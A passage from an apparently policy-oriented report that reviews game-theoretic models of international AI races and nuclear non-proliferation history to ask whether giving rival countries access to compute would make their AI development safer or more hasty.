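*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on whether real people gamble when they are losing. In the experiment, 338 people played a race online in pairs. Each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

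The player who was ahead at the end won a prize. But the more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, the more likely they were to suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the rival's behaviour mattered most. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

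The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and stopped being significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Players who had just chosen unsafe development did not become more careful when they were ahead.

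Fernández Domingos and Han point out that they can show only associations, not causes. The players also risked only their own money, and none of them received help catching up. Still, if haste spreads mainly by imitation, a lagging country given more compute may keep rushing as long as it sees the leader rushing.

### When a small lead decides the race

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. State i beats state j with probability

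exp(m × kᵢ) / [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)],

where k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.3 in k gives a state a 57% chance of winning if m is 1, and a 95% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the older model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because taking a risk is more likely to change who wins. When m is close to zero, neither state takes any risk, however close they are. A narrow gap is therefore dangerous mainly when a small lead is worth a lot. This may be true of a contest for military supremacy, but most firms and public services can adopt AI a few months after their competitors and survive.

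Decisiveness (m) also determines whether it is good for rivals to know each other's position. Rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. In an example with high enmity, the race is safer when each state knows the other's capability than when it knows only its own, unless m is above 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with historical cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. With better information, the United States might have been more patient. In the case of Sputnik, information had the opposite effect. The launch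 in October 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. The cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and all of them have other possible explanations.

Sharing compute would probably narrow the gap and make its size better known. A cloud provider can see roughly how much compute a customer uses, so Ardia would have a better idea of how far Brenland had come. That could calm Ardia if Brenland turned out to be weaker than Ardia had feared, but it would alarm Ardia if the two were nearly level and believed that a few weeks would decide the race.

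The race in the model also becomes more dangerous when the loser's technology can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. This applies to ordinary deployment, since Brenland's air defences can malfunction whether or not Ardia's are better.

### When rivals draw level

In the race-or-pause model by Roussel and colleagues, states can stop altogether. Both tend to race when they are nearly level. When the gap is wide, the leader may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it has little chance otherwise.

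The paper's formulas imply a less simple path as the gap closes. Suppose that the loser gets nothing, and that both states consider a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe victory is good. With fairly low uncertainty about the technology, the results are as follows:

| Leader's advantage | Stable outcome | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Only the laggard races | 3% |
| 0.1 | Both race | 15% |
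| 0 | Both pause or both race | 0% or 15% |

When the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader can no longer count on winning, so it starts to race too. If the gap disappears, the former laggard has an even chance of winning after a joint pause and no longer needs to race. Both states would then keep to a pause as long as each trusted the other to do so.

A joint pause is easiest to sustain at exact parity. The states will keep to it if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, rising to 3.9 times when the leader's advantage is 0.3. Below 1.6, they race even at parity. If the winner's advantage is only half as large, a joint pause is stable at all three gaps in the table.

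Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also find that equal rivals may pause together. They model two firms, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and danger arises when the more capable firm gets ahead of it.

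A follower adds no danger while it catches up, because the danger depends only on the leader's position. In the careful equilibrium, the follower races until it is level with the leader. The leader may wait for it, unless safety knowledge is so far behind that the leader prefers to race forever. Once they are level, the firms pause until safety knowledge has caught up, and then advance no faster than it does.

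Tied firms pause only if the hazard (the rate at which racing brings disaster) is high enough. In one of the paper's examples, they always race if the hazard is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, a race that never stops is not an equilibrium. The lower limit is what a firm gains when both race instead of pausing, and the upper limit is what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing.

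Secrecy makes joint restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys can build a lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar problem in a race that firms can't rejoin once they stop. Firms may race until disaster strikes if they can't see each other's decisions clearly or doubt that their rival is rational.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, because the two concern different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety once, using what it knows of a rival's capability to decide how many corners to cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms keep choosing, so a firm that sees its rival holding back can respond by holding back too. A scheme for sharing compute would therefore do more good if it revealed whether each country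 was holding back than if it revealed only how capable each country was.

Greater fear of disaster does not always make rivals more patient. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), catastrophe affects every country's payoff in the same way and cancels out when a country compares waiting with deploying. If disaster is as likely when Ardia deploys first as when Brenland does, Brenland cannot protect itself by waiting. The hope that equal rivals will pause therefore depends on their believing that their own restraint makes disaster less likely.

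A pause is also harder to police when the rivals are equals. In Gan's model of two countries, deterring the follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring when it has as much compute as the leader. In the paper's main example, just doubling the cost of monitoring would make a voluntary pause unworkable from the start.

### What the models predict

The models give different answers largely because they place the danger in different hands.

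| Model | When the gap shrinks | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader takes more risk | The best score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster |
| Stafford and colleagues | Risk falls if the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, and rises otherwise | A laggard that catches up can use the technology more safely |
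| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Risk rises if a small lead is worth a lot | Luck also affects who wins |
| Roussel and colleagues | The leader joins the race, but both may pause at parity | Each state chooses once, and only between racing and pausing |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Rivals that have drawn level may both pause if the hazard is high enough | Only the leader's progress creates danger, and rivals can respond to each other |

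Three of these models allow that a laggard may become more careful once it has caught up or nearly caught up. Before then, narrowing the gap can increase the danger, either because the leader becomes alarmed or because the laggard begins to have a chance of winning. None of the models supports the simpler claim that a smaller gap makes countries more patient.

Reducing enmity is more reliable than reducing the gap because it lowers the danger or leaves it unchanged in every model in the table except Fudenberg and Koh's. In that model, firms gain more from racing together when they harm each other less. If each firm's progress hurt its rival half as much in the example above, tied firms would pause only if the hazard were at least 0.75, instead of 0.5. This exception matters most for allies and business partners, who may hurry because they benefit from progress rather than because they fear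 each other.

### Ardia, Brenland and Cormark

Brenland is about eight months behind Ardia and has developers who can use more compute, so it is the kind of laggard that might gamble. Its generals may hate the prospect of Ardia winning and already plan to field air defences they have not finished testing. In that case, helping Brenland catch up could make it more careful, provided it used the compute to understand its systems better. But if its generals are still waiting because they consider the systems too risky, the same help could lead them to deploy, which it was meant to prevent.

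An ordinary subsidy would not bring Brenland level with Ardia, because equal shares would require Ardia to hand over almost a third of the world's compute. Ardia's government would be unlikely to agree to that. A smaller transfer would leave Brenland closer but still behind, which is when a hostile laggard has the most reason to gamble and Ardia has the most reason to abandon a pause.

Ardia's reaction may matter more than Brenland's. Its developers have the strongest models and can run the most copies, so their mistakes could do the most damage. If they believe a short lead is decisive, a stronger Brenland will make them hastier. The effect would be much smaller in civilian fields such as medicine, where a hospital in Ardia loses little if one in Brenland adopts a diagnostic model first.

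Modest help would not make Cormark a contender at the frontier, so the models give no reason to fear that it would destabilise the race there or to expect that it would make anyone more careful.

Cormark's behaviour depends on the gap between it and the neighbour that competes for the same back-office contracts. Their race is decisive if the first to automate wins all the contracts, even though neither country's survival is at stake. If Ardia gave both countries the same amount of compute, both would be better equipped, but the gap between them would stay the same, and each would have about as much reason to skip tests as before. If Ardia gave compute only to Cormark, the neighbour would become the frustrated laggard.

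## What cheaper compute does to spending on safety

A country that gets more compute can use it to make its AI stronger or safer. Race models that fix each side's capability in advance leave out this choice, so we can't use them to predict whether Brenland would spend a subsidy on testing its air defences or on making them more powerful.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models players who buy compute, divide it between performance and safety, and compete for a prize. How they divide it depends on the safety-performance trade-off, which is how much making a system safer reduces speed or capability. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes the resulting dilemma, in which players weigh putting resources into performance, which raises their chance of winning, against putting them into safety, which lowers the risk of disaster.

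### How players divide their compute

A player's performance, p, depends on how much compute it devotes to performance, Xₚ:

p = B × Xₚ^β

B is the player's productivity, and β measures how strongly performance responds to compute. If β is 0.5, a player needs four times the compute to double its performance.

Safety, s, depends on the compute devoted to safety, Xₛ, and also on performance:

s = A × Xₛ^α ÷ p^θ

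A is productivity in safety work, α is how strongly safety responds to compute, and θ is the strength of the trade-off between performance and safety. If θ is 1, a system that performs 1% better is about 1% less safe unless the player spends more on safety. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. If θ is negative, better systems are easier to make safe. This might be true of self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are capable and safe.

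When there are two players, the first wins with probability

q₁ = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂),

so a player that performs twice as well as its rival wins two-thirds of the time. Each player avoids causing a disaster with probability s / (1 + s), which is 50% if s is 1 and 80% if s is 4. In the main version of the model, any player can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. The probability that nobody does, σ, is therefore the product of the players' separate probabilities. A player's expected payoff is

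u = σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xₛ + Xₚ),

where q is its own chance of winning, d is what a disaster would cost it, and r is the price of a unit of compute. Winning is worth 1 if there is no disaster, and losing is worth 0. All players choose at the same time, and in equilibrium none of them would gain by changing its choice alone.

### When cheaper compute makes everyone safer

When identical players pay the same price for compute, lowering that price makes disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β, and more likely if θ is above α/β.

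To see why, suppose that a player multiplies both its safety compute and its performance compute by c. The extra safety compute multiplies safety by c^α, but the extra performance divides it by c^(θβ). Overall, safety changes by a factor of

c^(α − θβ).

If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. The table shows what happens when two players who both start at a safety of 1 quadruple their compute and keep the same split:

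| Strength of the trade-off (θ) | Safety is multiplied by | Chance of no disaster, at first 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 34% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 17% |

When θ is 1.5, a player that used to split its compute equally would have to raise safety's share to 63% just to stay as safe as before.

The table illustrates how safety scales with compute. It does not show the equilibrium, because players will usually change their split when the price falls. With θ at 1.5, two identical players would always choose a safety level above 1.

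Suppose that both players start at a safety of 4, so the chance of no disaster is 64%, and that they lose only the prize if there is a disaster (d = 0). If the price of compute falls by three-quarters, each player buys roughly four times as much. In the model's new equilibrium, the chance of no disaster rises to 70% if θ is 0.5 and falls to 60% if θ is 1.5. If the players bought exactly four times as much compute and kept the same split, the chance would be 72% or 55%, respectively. In equilibrium, they offset part of the change by cutting the share for safety from 33% to 28% if θ is 0.5, and raising it from 50% to 57% if θ is 1.5.

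Nobody knows which side of the threshold real AI systems are on. Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off is probably more likely. They have plenty of evidence that performance grows with compute in the way the model assumes, but much less about safety. A 2022 study they cite, by Bai and colleagues, found that helpfulness and harmlessness in language models improve at similar rates as the models grow. That is mildly encouraging for chatbots, but it is little evidence about AI that controls weapons or carries out long tasks by itself.

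### Helping only one player

A donor can charge different players different prices, and cloud companies already give some AI developers special terms. In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single player can make the chance of disaster as small as the donor likes, provided that a disaster would do the players some harm. The other players can then hardly compete, so the subsidised player can buy a lot of safety and still win.

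Smaller subsidies can instead reduce safety. Unless the trade-off is weak, safety falls at first as one player's compute gets cheaper, and it recovers only once that player has an overwhelming advantage. A donor that ran out of money halfway through such a programme could leave everyone in more danger than if it had done nothing.

This is an argument for a monopoly, the opposite of equal access. Ardia would be the obvious choice, since it already leads. That would worry Brenland's generals, who might respond in ways the model leaves out, such as sabotage.

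If the donor can afford only a moderate subsidy, it matters who is better at turning compute into performance. Jensen and colleagues take two players, one twice as productive as the other, and halve the price of compute for one or both. When the trade-off is moderately strong, the safest policy is to help only the more productive player. When it is very strong, helping nobody is safest, and helping only the more productive player is the next safest.

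Helping the less productive player can be safer if safety measures only slightly reduce performance, because both players then keep spending on safety even in a close race. The main danger is then that the less productive player will be so far behind that it neglects safety to compete, and narrowing the gap reduces that danger.

When the trade-off is strong, a player that spends more on safety becomes much less competitive. If the players are nearly level, neither can risk falling behind, so both cut back on safety. A larger lead allows the more productive player to be careful. A subsidy to the laggard takes away that freedom without making the laggard much safer, because the laggard needs nearly all its compute to keep up.

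The result also depends on who can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, helping the less productive player is better only when θ is below −1, meaning that a 1% improvement in performance makes a system more than 1% safer without extra spending. Deployment is closer to the case where every player can cause a disaster. Levelling is more likely to work in that case, but the trade-off still has to be weak.

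### Helping the cautious player

In the model, whether a donor should prefer a recipient that worries about safety depends on what the recipient worries about.

One kind of cautious player believes that safety is hard to achieve, which in the model means it thinks A is low and expects to need a lot of compute to make its system safe. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the players disagree strongly enough about how hard safety is, it is safer to subsidise the more worried player, because one that considers safety trivially easy will spend little on it. If they disagree less, it can be safer to subsidise the less worried player. If any player can cause a disaster, subsidising the more worried player isn't guaranteed to be safer, even when they disagree strongly.

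Another kind of cautious player has a high d because it believes a disaster would be very harmful. In many cases, subsidising its less worried rival is safer than subsidising the cautious player. The rival reacts more strongly to competition, so it cuts corners to keep up if a subsidy puts the cautious player ahead. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it feels less pressure and can spend more on safety, while the cautious player doesn't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

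These results assume that every player knows exactly what the others believe. But a government that subsidises foreign compute has to rely on what other governments tell it, and any of them could claim to care about safety to get cheap chips. Even if it could accurately rank countries by caution, it would also need to know how strong the trade-off is to decide who should get the subsidy.

### What changes when the players are countries

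In the model, better performance affects who wins the prize but not how large the prize is. In practice, a country benefits from better AI even if it has no rival. Cormark's clinics would gain from a more accurate diagnostic model even if every neighbouring country had the same one. A heavily subsidised country might therefore keep spending compute on performance after its rivals had given up. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result about very large subsidies is no longer strictly true if performance has value of its own.

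The loser's payoff is also fixed at zero, so a subsidy can't improve the outcome of coming second, which is one of the main ways it might make a country more patient. The payoff is the same whether the loser merely misses out on a prize or falls under the winner's control, a possibility that Roussel and colleagues include in their model. The model here may therefore understate both the fear that drives countries to cut corners and how much a subsidy could relieve it.

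For Cormark, the most important omission is that players can't enter or leave the race. Cheaper compute could lead a country that only used foreign models to build its own, or keep a country in a race it would otherwise have abandoned. In the case where quadrupling compute raised the chance of avoiding disaster from 25% to 34%, adding a third player as safe as the other two would lower that chance to 20%, even if the first two did not react to the newcomer. Cheaper compute can therefore increase the risk of disaster by attracting new players, even when the trade-off is weak.

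The first two players probably would react. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, each of two laboratories will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole race) by at least 0.05. This threshold rises to 0.083 with three laboratories and 0.106 with four. The model assumes that the danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, so each is responsible for a smaller share of it when there are more.

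Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at a critical market size. Below that size, firms expect to gain from developing the AI. Above it, they expect the AI to do more harm than good but race anyway, because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if they stayed out. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, co-author Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. One kind of newcomer can still help in their model, a public project that puts safety before speed and so encourages private firms to be more careful. A public compute programme would count as such a project only if its purpose was to put safety first.

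The model also assumes that compute is the only thing players need to buy. Jensen and colleagues made this assumption partly for simplicity and partly because developers can adjust their stock of chips more easily than their staff. But the checks that a country skips when it deploys AI hastily often require testers, trial sites and time. If such checks benefit little from compute, α is low, and so is the threshold that θ must stay below. With β at 0.5, reducing α from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.5. A subsidy that pays only for chips is therefore more likely to backfire than one that also pays for testers.

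The players also choose only once, so they can't respond if a rival begins to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can respond, but both firms may still race even when safety knowledge grows almost as fast as they can develop AI. So compute that speeds up safety research may not be enough to stop a race if each side expects the other to continue.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values and kept the claims that held in every case they tried, rather than deriving them by algebra. For a policy-maker, this matters less than the missing value of θ, because the direction of the main result depends on θ.

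### Paying for safe conduct

A general subsidy lowers the price of performance compute as well as safety compute. Jensen and colleagues leave the study of discounts given in return for safety to later research, but their equations can be used to calculate what a narrower subsidy could do. In the example that started with a 64% chance of no disaster, if only safety compute becomes three-quarters cheaper, the chance rises to 75% when θ is 0.5 and to 72% when θ is 1.5. The narrower subsidy therefore raises the chance on both sides of the threshold, while the general one raised it only when the trade-off was weak.

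Players that feel safer compete harder, as the laboratories in Gan's model do, and this offsets some of the benefit. If θ is 1.5, the players buy 50% more performance compute than before.

A donor can't easily limit a subsidy to safety, however, because chips used for safety tests can also be used to improve performance. Suppose Brenland already uses 10,000 chips for safety tests and receives 10,000 more for that purpose. It could run the tests on the new chips and move the old ones to performance. The donor would see its chips used as agreed, but Brenland would be no more careful than if they had come without conditions. To avoid this, the donor could pay Brenland for completing safety work, such as a full trial, instead of subsidizing its purchases.

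*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards for safe developers with punishments for unsafe ones. In its model, two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. A safe developer advances one step per round, while an unsafe one advances faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Over time, developers copy those that do better.

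If unsafe developers advance 1.5 steps per round, the outcome depends on their risk of disaster:

| Risk of disaster | Best for the developers as a group | What they end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

The first threshold is the risk at which the extra speed stops being worth it for the group. An unsafe group moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, so it does better as long as its chance of avoiding disaster is above two-thirds. The second threshold is much higher because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one reaches the target first and takes the whole prize. Between the two thresholds, unsafe developers keep winning even though all the developers would be better off if everyone were safe.

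In this model, a safe developer rewards another safe developer by giving up some of its own speed to make the recipient faster, perhaps by sharing knowledge or lending staff. This works only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the net gain is one step per round, safe developers that reward each other can compete with unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 56%, instead of 78%.

Punishment means slowing an unsafe developer down, for example by refusing to work with it. It usually reduces unsafe behaviour more than rewards do, and it can help even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. But effective punishment can also stop developers from taking risks below 33%, even though taking them would benefit the group. Rewards don't have this drawback. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger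 is clearly high.

Jensen and colleagues treat these incentives as subsidies and taxes that a government could use. They add that competing governments may regulate too little, for fear of holding back their own developers. Countries could also use compute to reward or punish each other. Ardia could reward Brenland with extra chips after each completed trial, or punish it by cutting off the supply after a skipped one. The reward would be a greater sacrifice for Ardia than for an outside donor, because Ardia could have used those chips in the race.

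People may respond less to danger than the developers in this model do. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han used the same speeds as the model, and its three levels of risk fall into the three ranges in the table. Under the model, safe play should have prevailed in the riskiest group, but it was no more common there than in the middle one. The thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how large a reward a real government would need.

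A donor could also let countries decide whether to accept conditions. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) extends the same model by letting the two developers agree, before each race, to act safely. If a developer breaks the agreement, its partner or an outside institution punishes it, but a developer that never agreed is free to take risks.

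These agreements reduce unsafe development when the risk is in the middle range, without suppressing it when the risk is low. In part of the middle range, the most successful developers act safely if their rival also commits, develop unsafely if it refuses, and punish a rival that commits and then cheats. A developer therefore gains little by refusing to commit, because its rival will then develop unsafely too. An unconditional subsidy gives no such reason to be careful, because the recipient gets the compute whatever it does.

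*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises this work and adds that the conflict between individual and common interests is much weaker when some developers have far more connections and influence than others. Countries also differ in this way, since Ardia supplies compute to many countries and Cormark to none. But the finding concerns how behaviour spreads by imitation, and governments may not copy a supplier they fear.

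Voluntary agreements work less well when punishment is weak or expensive, because some developers then promise to be safe and break that promise. In the model, an outside institution can do the punishing, but no institution can punish both Ardia and Brenland. Ardia has some power over Cormark, because it can stop renting out the compute that Cormark depends on.

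## Access to compute in exchange for restraint

No institution can enforce an agreement between Ardia and Brenland, so exchanging compute for restraint works only as long as both gain more from keeping the agreement than from breaking it.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain of this kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. Unlike unconditional benefit sharing, the bargain ends if either side stops doing its part.

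### A bargain that enforces itself

Two states build up knowledge of AI over many rounds, and one starts ahead. Each round has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident with a new system, which harms both states.
3. A discovery by the leading state may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains in every later round, and the loser loses.
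4. If neither state has reached the breakthrough, the leader can pass on some of its knowledge.

Sharing reduces the leader's earnings, because a state earns α per round from a discovery that only it has, but α/2 from one that both states have.

Without a bargain, both states do research, at least until one falls too far behind to continue. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both return to racing permanently.

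In one of the paper's examples, each state expects to lose 0.25 per round to failures for every state that does research. When the laggard stops research, this loss falls from 0.5 to 0.25 for both states, and the laggard also saves the research cost of 1. The leader no longer risks losing the race. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but receives technology the leader has already tested, so it avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

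Ardia, the leader, keeps sharing compute because Brenland, the laggard, could start racing again. Brenland's engineers therefore help preserve the agreement even while they are not working on the forbidden technology, as long as Ardia believes they could return to it and win.

The bargain can hold even with some secrecy. In one extension of the model, the leader notices the laggard's research only if it causes a failure. For some parameter values, the laggard is still no better off cheating, for example when the breakthrough is a long way off or failures are very harmful. In another extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. That deal can break down through bad luck, because a leader that has found nothing new for a long time may have nothing left to share.

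### Why money may not buy restraint

Ardia could pay Brenland to stop, but Ardia would have no reason to continue paying once it was far enough ahead. Suppose Brenland is two discoveries behind when it accepts the money. After Ardia makes ten more, Brenland is twelve behind and can no longer threaten to win.

Brenland can foresee this and would do better to resume racing shortly before the payments end. Ardia can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so neither side is willing to begin. A single large payment also fails, because Brenland can take the money and keep racing.

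Payments work in some versions of the model, including a few in which sharing technology does not. If discoveries are rare, for instance, the gap widens so slowly that Brenland can expect payments for a long time. Where sharing works, payments tend to fail if ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far away.

Whether compute is more like money or more like knowledge depends on the terms on which it is provided. Stafford and Trager mention access to an AI system through the leader's servers as another way to compensate a laggard without teaching it how the technology works. Such access could improve Brenland's clinics, but its developers would learn little from it and would fall further behind. Chips that Brenland owned would preserve its ability to race, but they would also help it break its promise.

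In a compute bargain, therefore, the terms that best protect Ardia from being cheated also give Brenland the least power to make Ardia keep its promise.

### When the gap is right for a bargain

The effect of the gap between the leader and the laggard depends on how much states gain from ordinary discoveries before the breakthrough. If they gain little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, with or without a bargain. If they gain a great deal, no bargain holds, however large or small the gap is.

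Between these extremes, a deal may require a gap between the leader and the laggard that is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. This is because a laggard that is very close behind prefers to try to win, while a leader that is far ahead prefers to keep its discoveries. The table shows two of their examples, which differ only in how much the loser of the race suffers in each later round.

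| Laggard's distance behind | Loser suffers a cost of 4 | Loser suffers a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | The laggard refuses | The leader refuses |
| 2 discoveries | Both accept | The leader refuses |
| 3 or more discoveries | The leader refuses | The leader refuses |

Higher stakes make the bargain possible here because the leader becomes more afraid of losing. In the earlier air defence example, Brenland is most dangerous when it is close enough to gamble on winning, which is also when Ardia has the most reason to offer it something.

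Cormark poses no such threat, so it would usually have nothing to bargain with unless its failures would do serious harm abroad. In the model, if failures are harmful enough, the leader will share with a laggard, however far behind, to stop it from experimenting. Ardia might therefore offer Cormark access to compute in exchange for not building risky biological models, but it has little reason to make such an offer for better testing of Cormark's benefits system.

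### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main historical example of this kind of bargain. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries without the bomb. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between the states that had nuclear weapons and the rest. Some were close to being able to build their own.

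The superpowers revised the draft, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, which must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although around forty could build them. Stafford and Trager argue that help with civilian nuclear technology was essential to persuading countries to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They see the Goldilocks effect in the negotiations, since some countries were close enough to building a bomb to worry the superpowers but not so close that they refused to stop pursuing one.

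Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the historian Dane Swango disputes this reading. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it also helped some countries outside the treaty. The link between help and renunciation tightened after India's nuclear test in 1974, when most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Alliances also matter, because a country under American protection has less need for a bomb of its own.

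Unlike in the model, the leaders already had the bomb when they used the treaty to ask others not to build it. Brenland still has a chance of winning, so asking it to stop is much harder.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Offering one technology in exchange for restraint on another can fail if the first helps to build the second. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, concludes that this happened with nuclear technology. To study why countries provide civilian nuclear help, Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, gathered data on more than 2,000 agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000.

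According to *Spreading Temptation*, even training scientists or supplying ordinary reactors made recipients more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. Stafford and Trager report that the same research also found that countries in the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. Assistance may therefore have made proliferation more likely, while the attached promise not to build weapons made it less likely.

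The IAEA's own aid shows a similar pattern. Between 1972 and 2000, countries with more IAEA projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium exploration and reactor design, were more likely to have a weapons programme. The predicted probability of a programme in a given year was 0.14% with the average of 0.7 active projects and 0.75% with 4.1. For a country like Iran in 2000, a similar increase in projects raised the predicted probability by 12 percentage points. But this doesn't prove that the aid caused the programmes, because a government that already wanted a bomb had good reason to ask for it.

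*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) looks at power reactors instead of agreements or aid projects. It compares how often countries with and without reactors started to pursue nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000, treating each country in each year as one observation.

| Country's reactors | Observations | Yearly chance of starting to pursue weapons |
|---|---|---|
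| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The last figure represents only about four cases, including Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor when it began its weapons programme. Once Miller accounts for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with reactors operating or under construction have 1.4 times the odds of seeking weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven.

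Energy programmes also gave countries that sought the bomb no clear advantage. Four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. Miller acknowledges that such small numbers make it hard to detect an effect. The evidence therefore casts doubt on a large effect but does not rule out a modest one.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because signing an agreement is different from having a reactor. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Training gives a country knowledge it can keep even if it later breaks with its supplier, while a reactor usually keeps it dependent on foreign fuel and parts.

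Miller argues that dependence on foreign fuel suppliers restrains countries from pursuing nuclear weapons. When the study appeared, thirty-one countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Reactors also attract inspectors and spies, so a government that wants to hide a weapons programme may do better without them. Iraq, Israel and North Korea all made secret progress towards weapons without a nuclear energy programme.

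This suggests that supplying compute as a continuing service gives the supplier more influence than a one-off transfer of skills or model parameters. But the nuclear studies measure whether countries sought or acquired a weapon, not whether they tested their reactors more carefully, which would be closer to the question of hasty deployment.

### Assured fuel as a substitute for enrichment

Enrichment plants are a particular worry because they can make both reactor fuel and material for bombs. The IAEA therefore set up a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, and the bank received its stock in 2019. Eligible countries can buy from it if their normal supply fails for political reasons, so they have less need for their own enrichment plants.

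There is no clear case of a country giving up uranium enrichment because of the nuclear fuel bank. Buyers do not have to renounce enrichment, so the bank offers them reassurance about supply rather than a trade. It also insures against a rare event, since for decades no blocked fuel supply had interrupted nuclear power production.

Explicit bargains have achieved more. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* describes two agreements in which the United States offered civilian nuclear cooperation and the recipient promised not to make nuclear fuel. The United Arab Emirates accepted this condition in 2009, and Taiwan did later. But neither had an enrichment plant to close, and it is much easier to give up an unbuilt plant than one that already employs engineers and has military supporters.

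If compute works the same way, an offer of assured access will have more effect on Cormark, which has no frontier programme, than on Brenland, which has one.

### How compute differs from uranium

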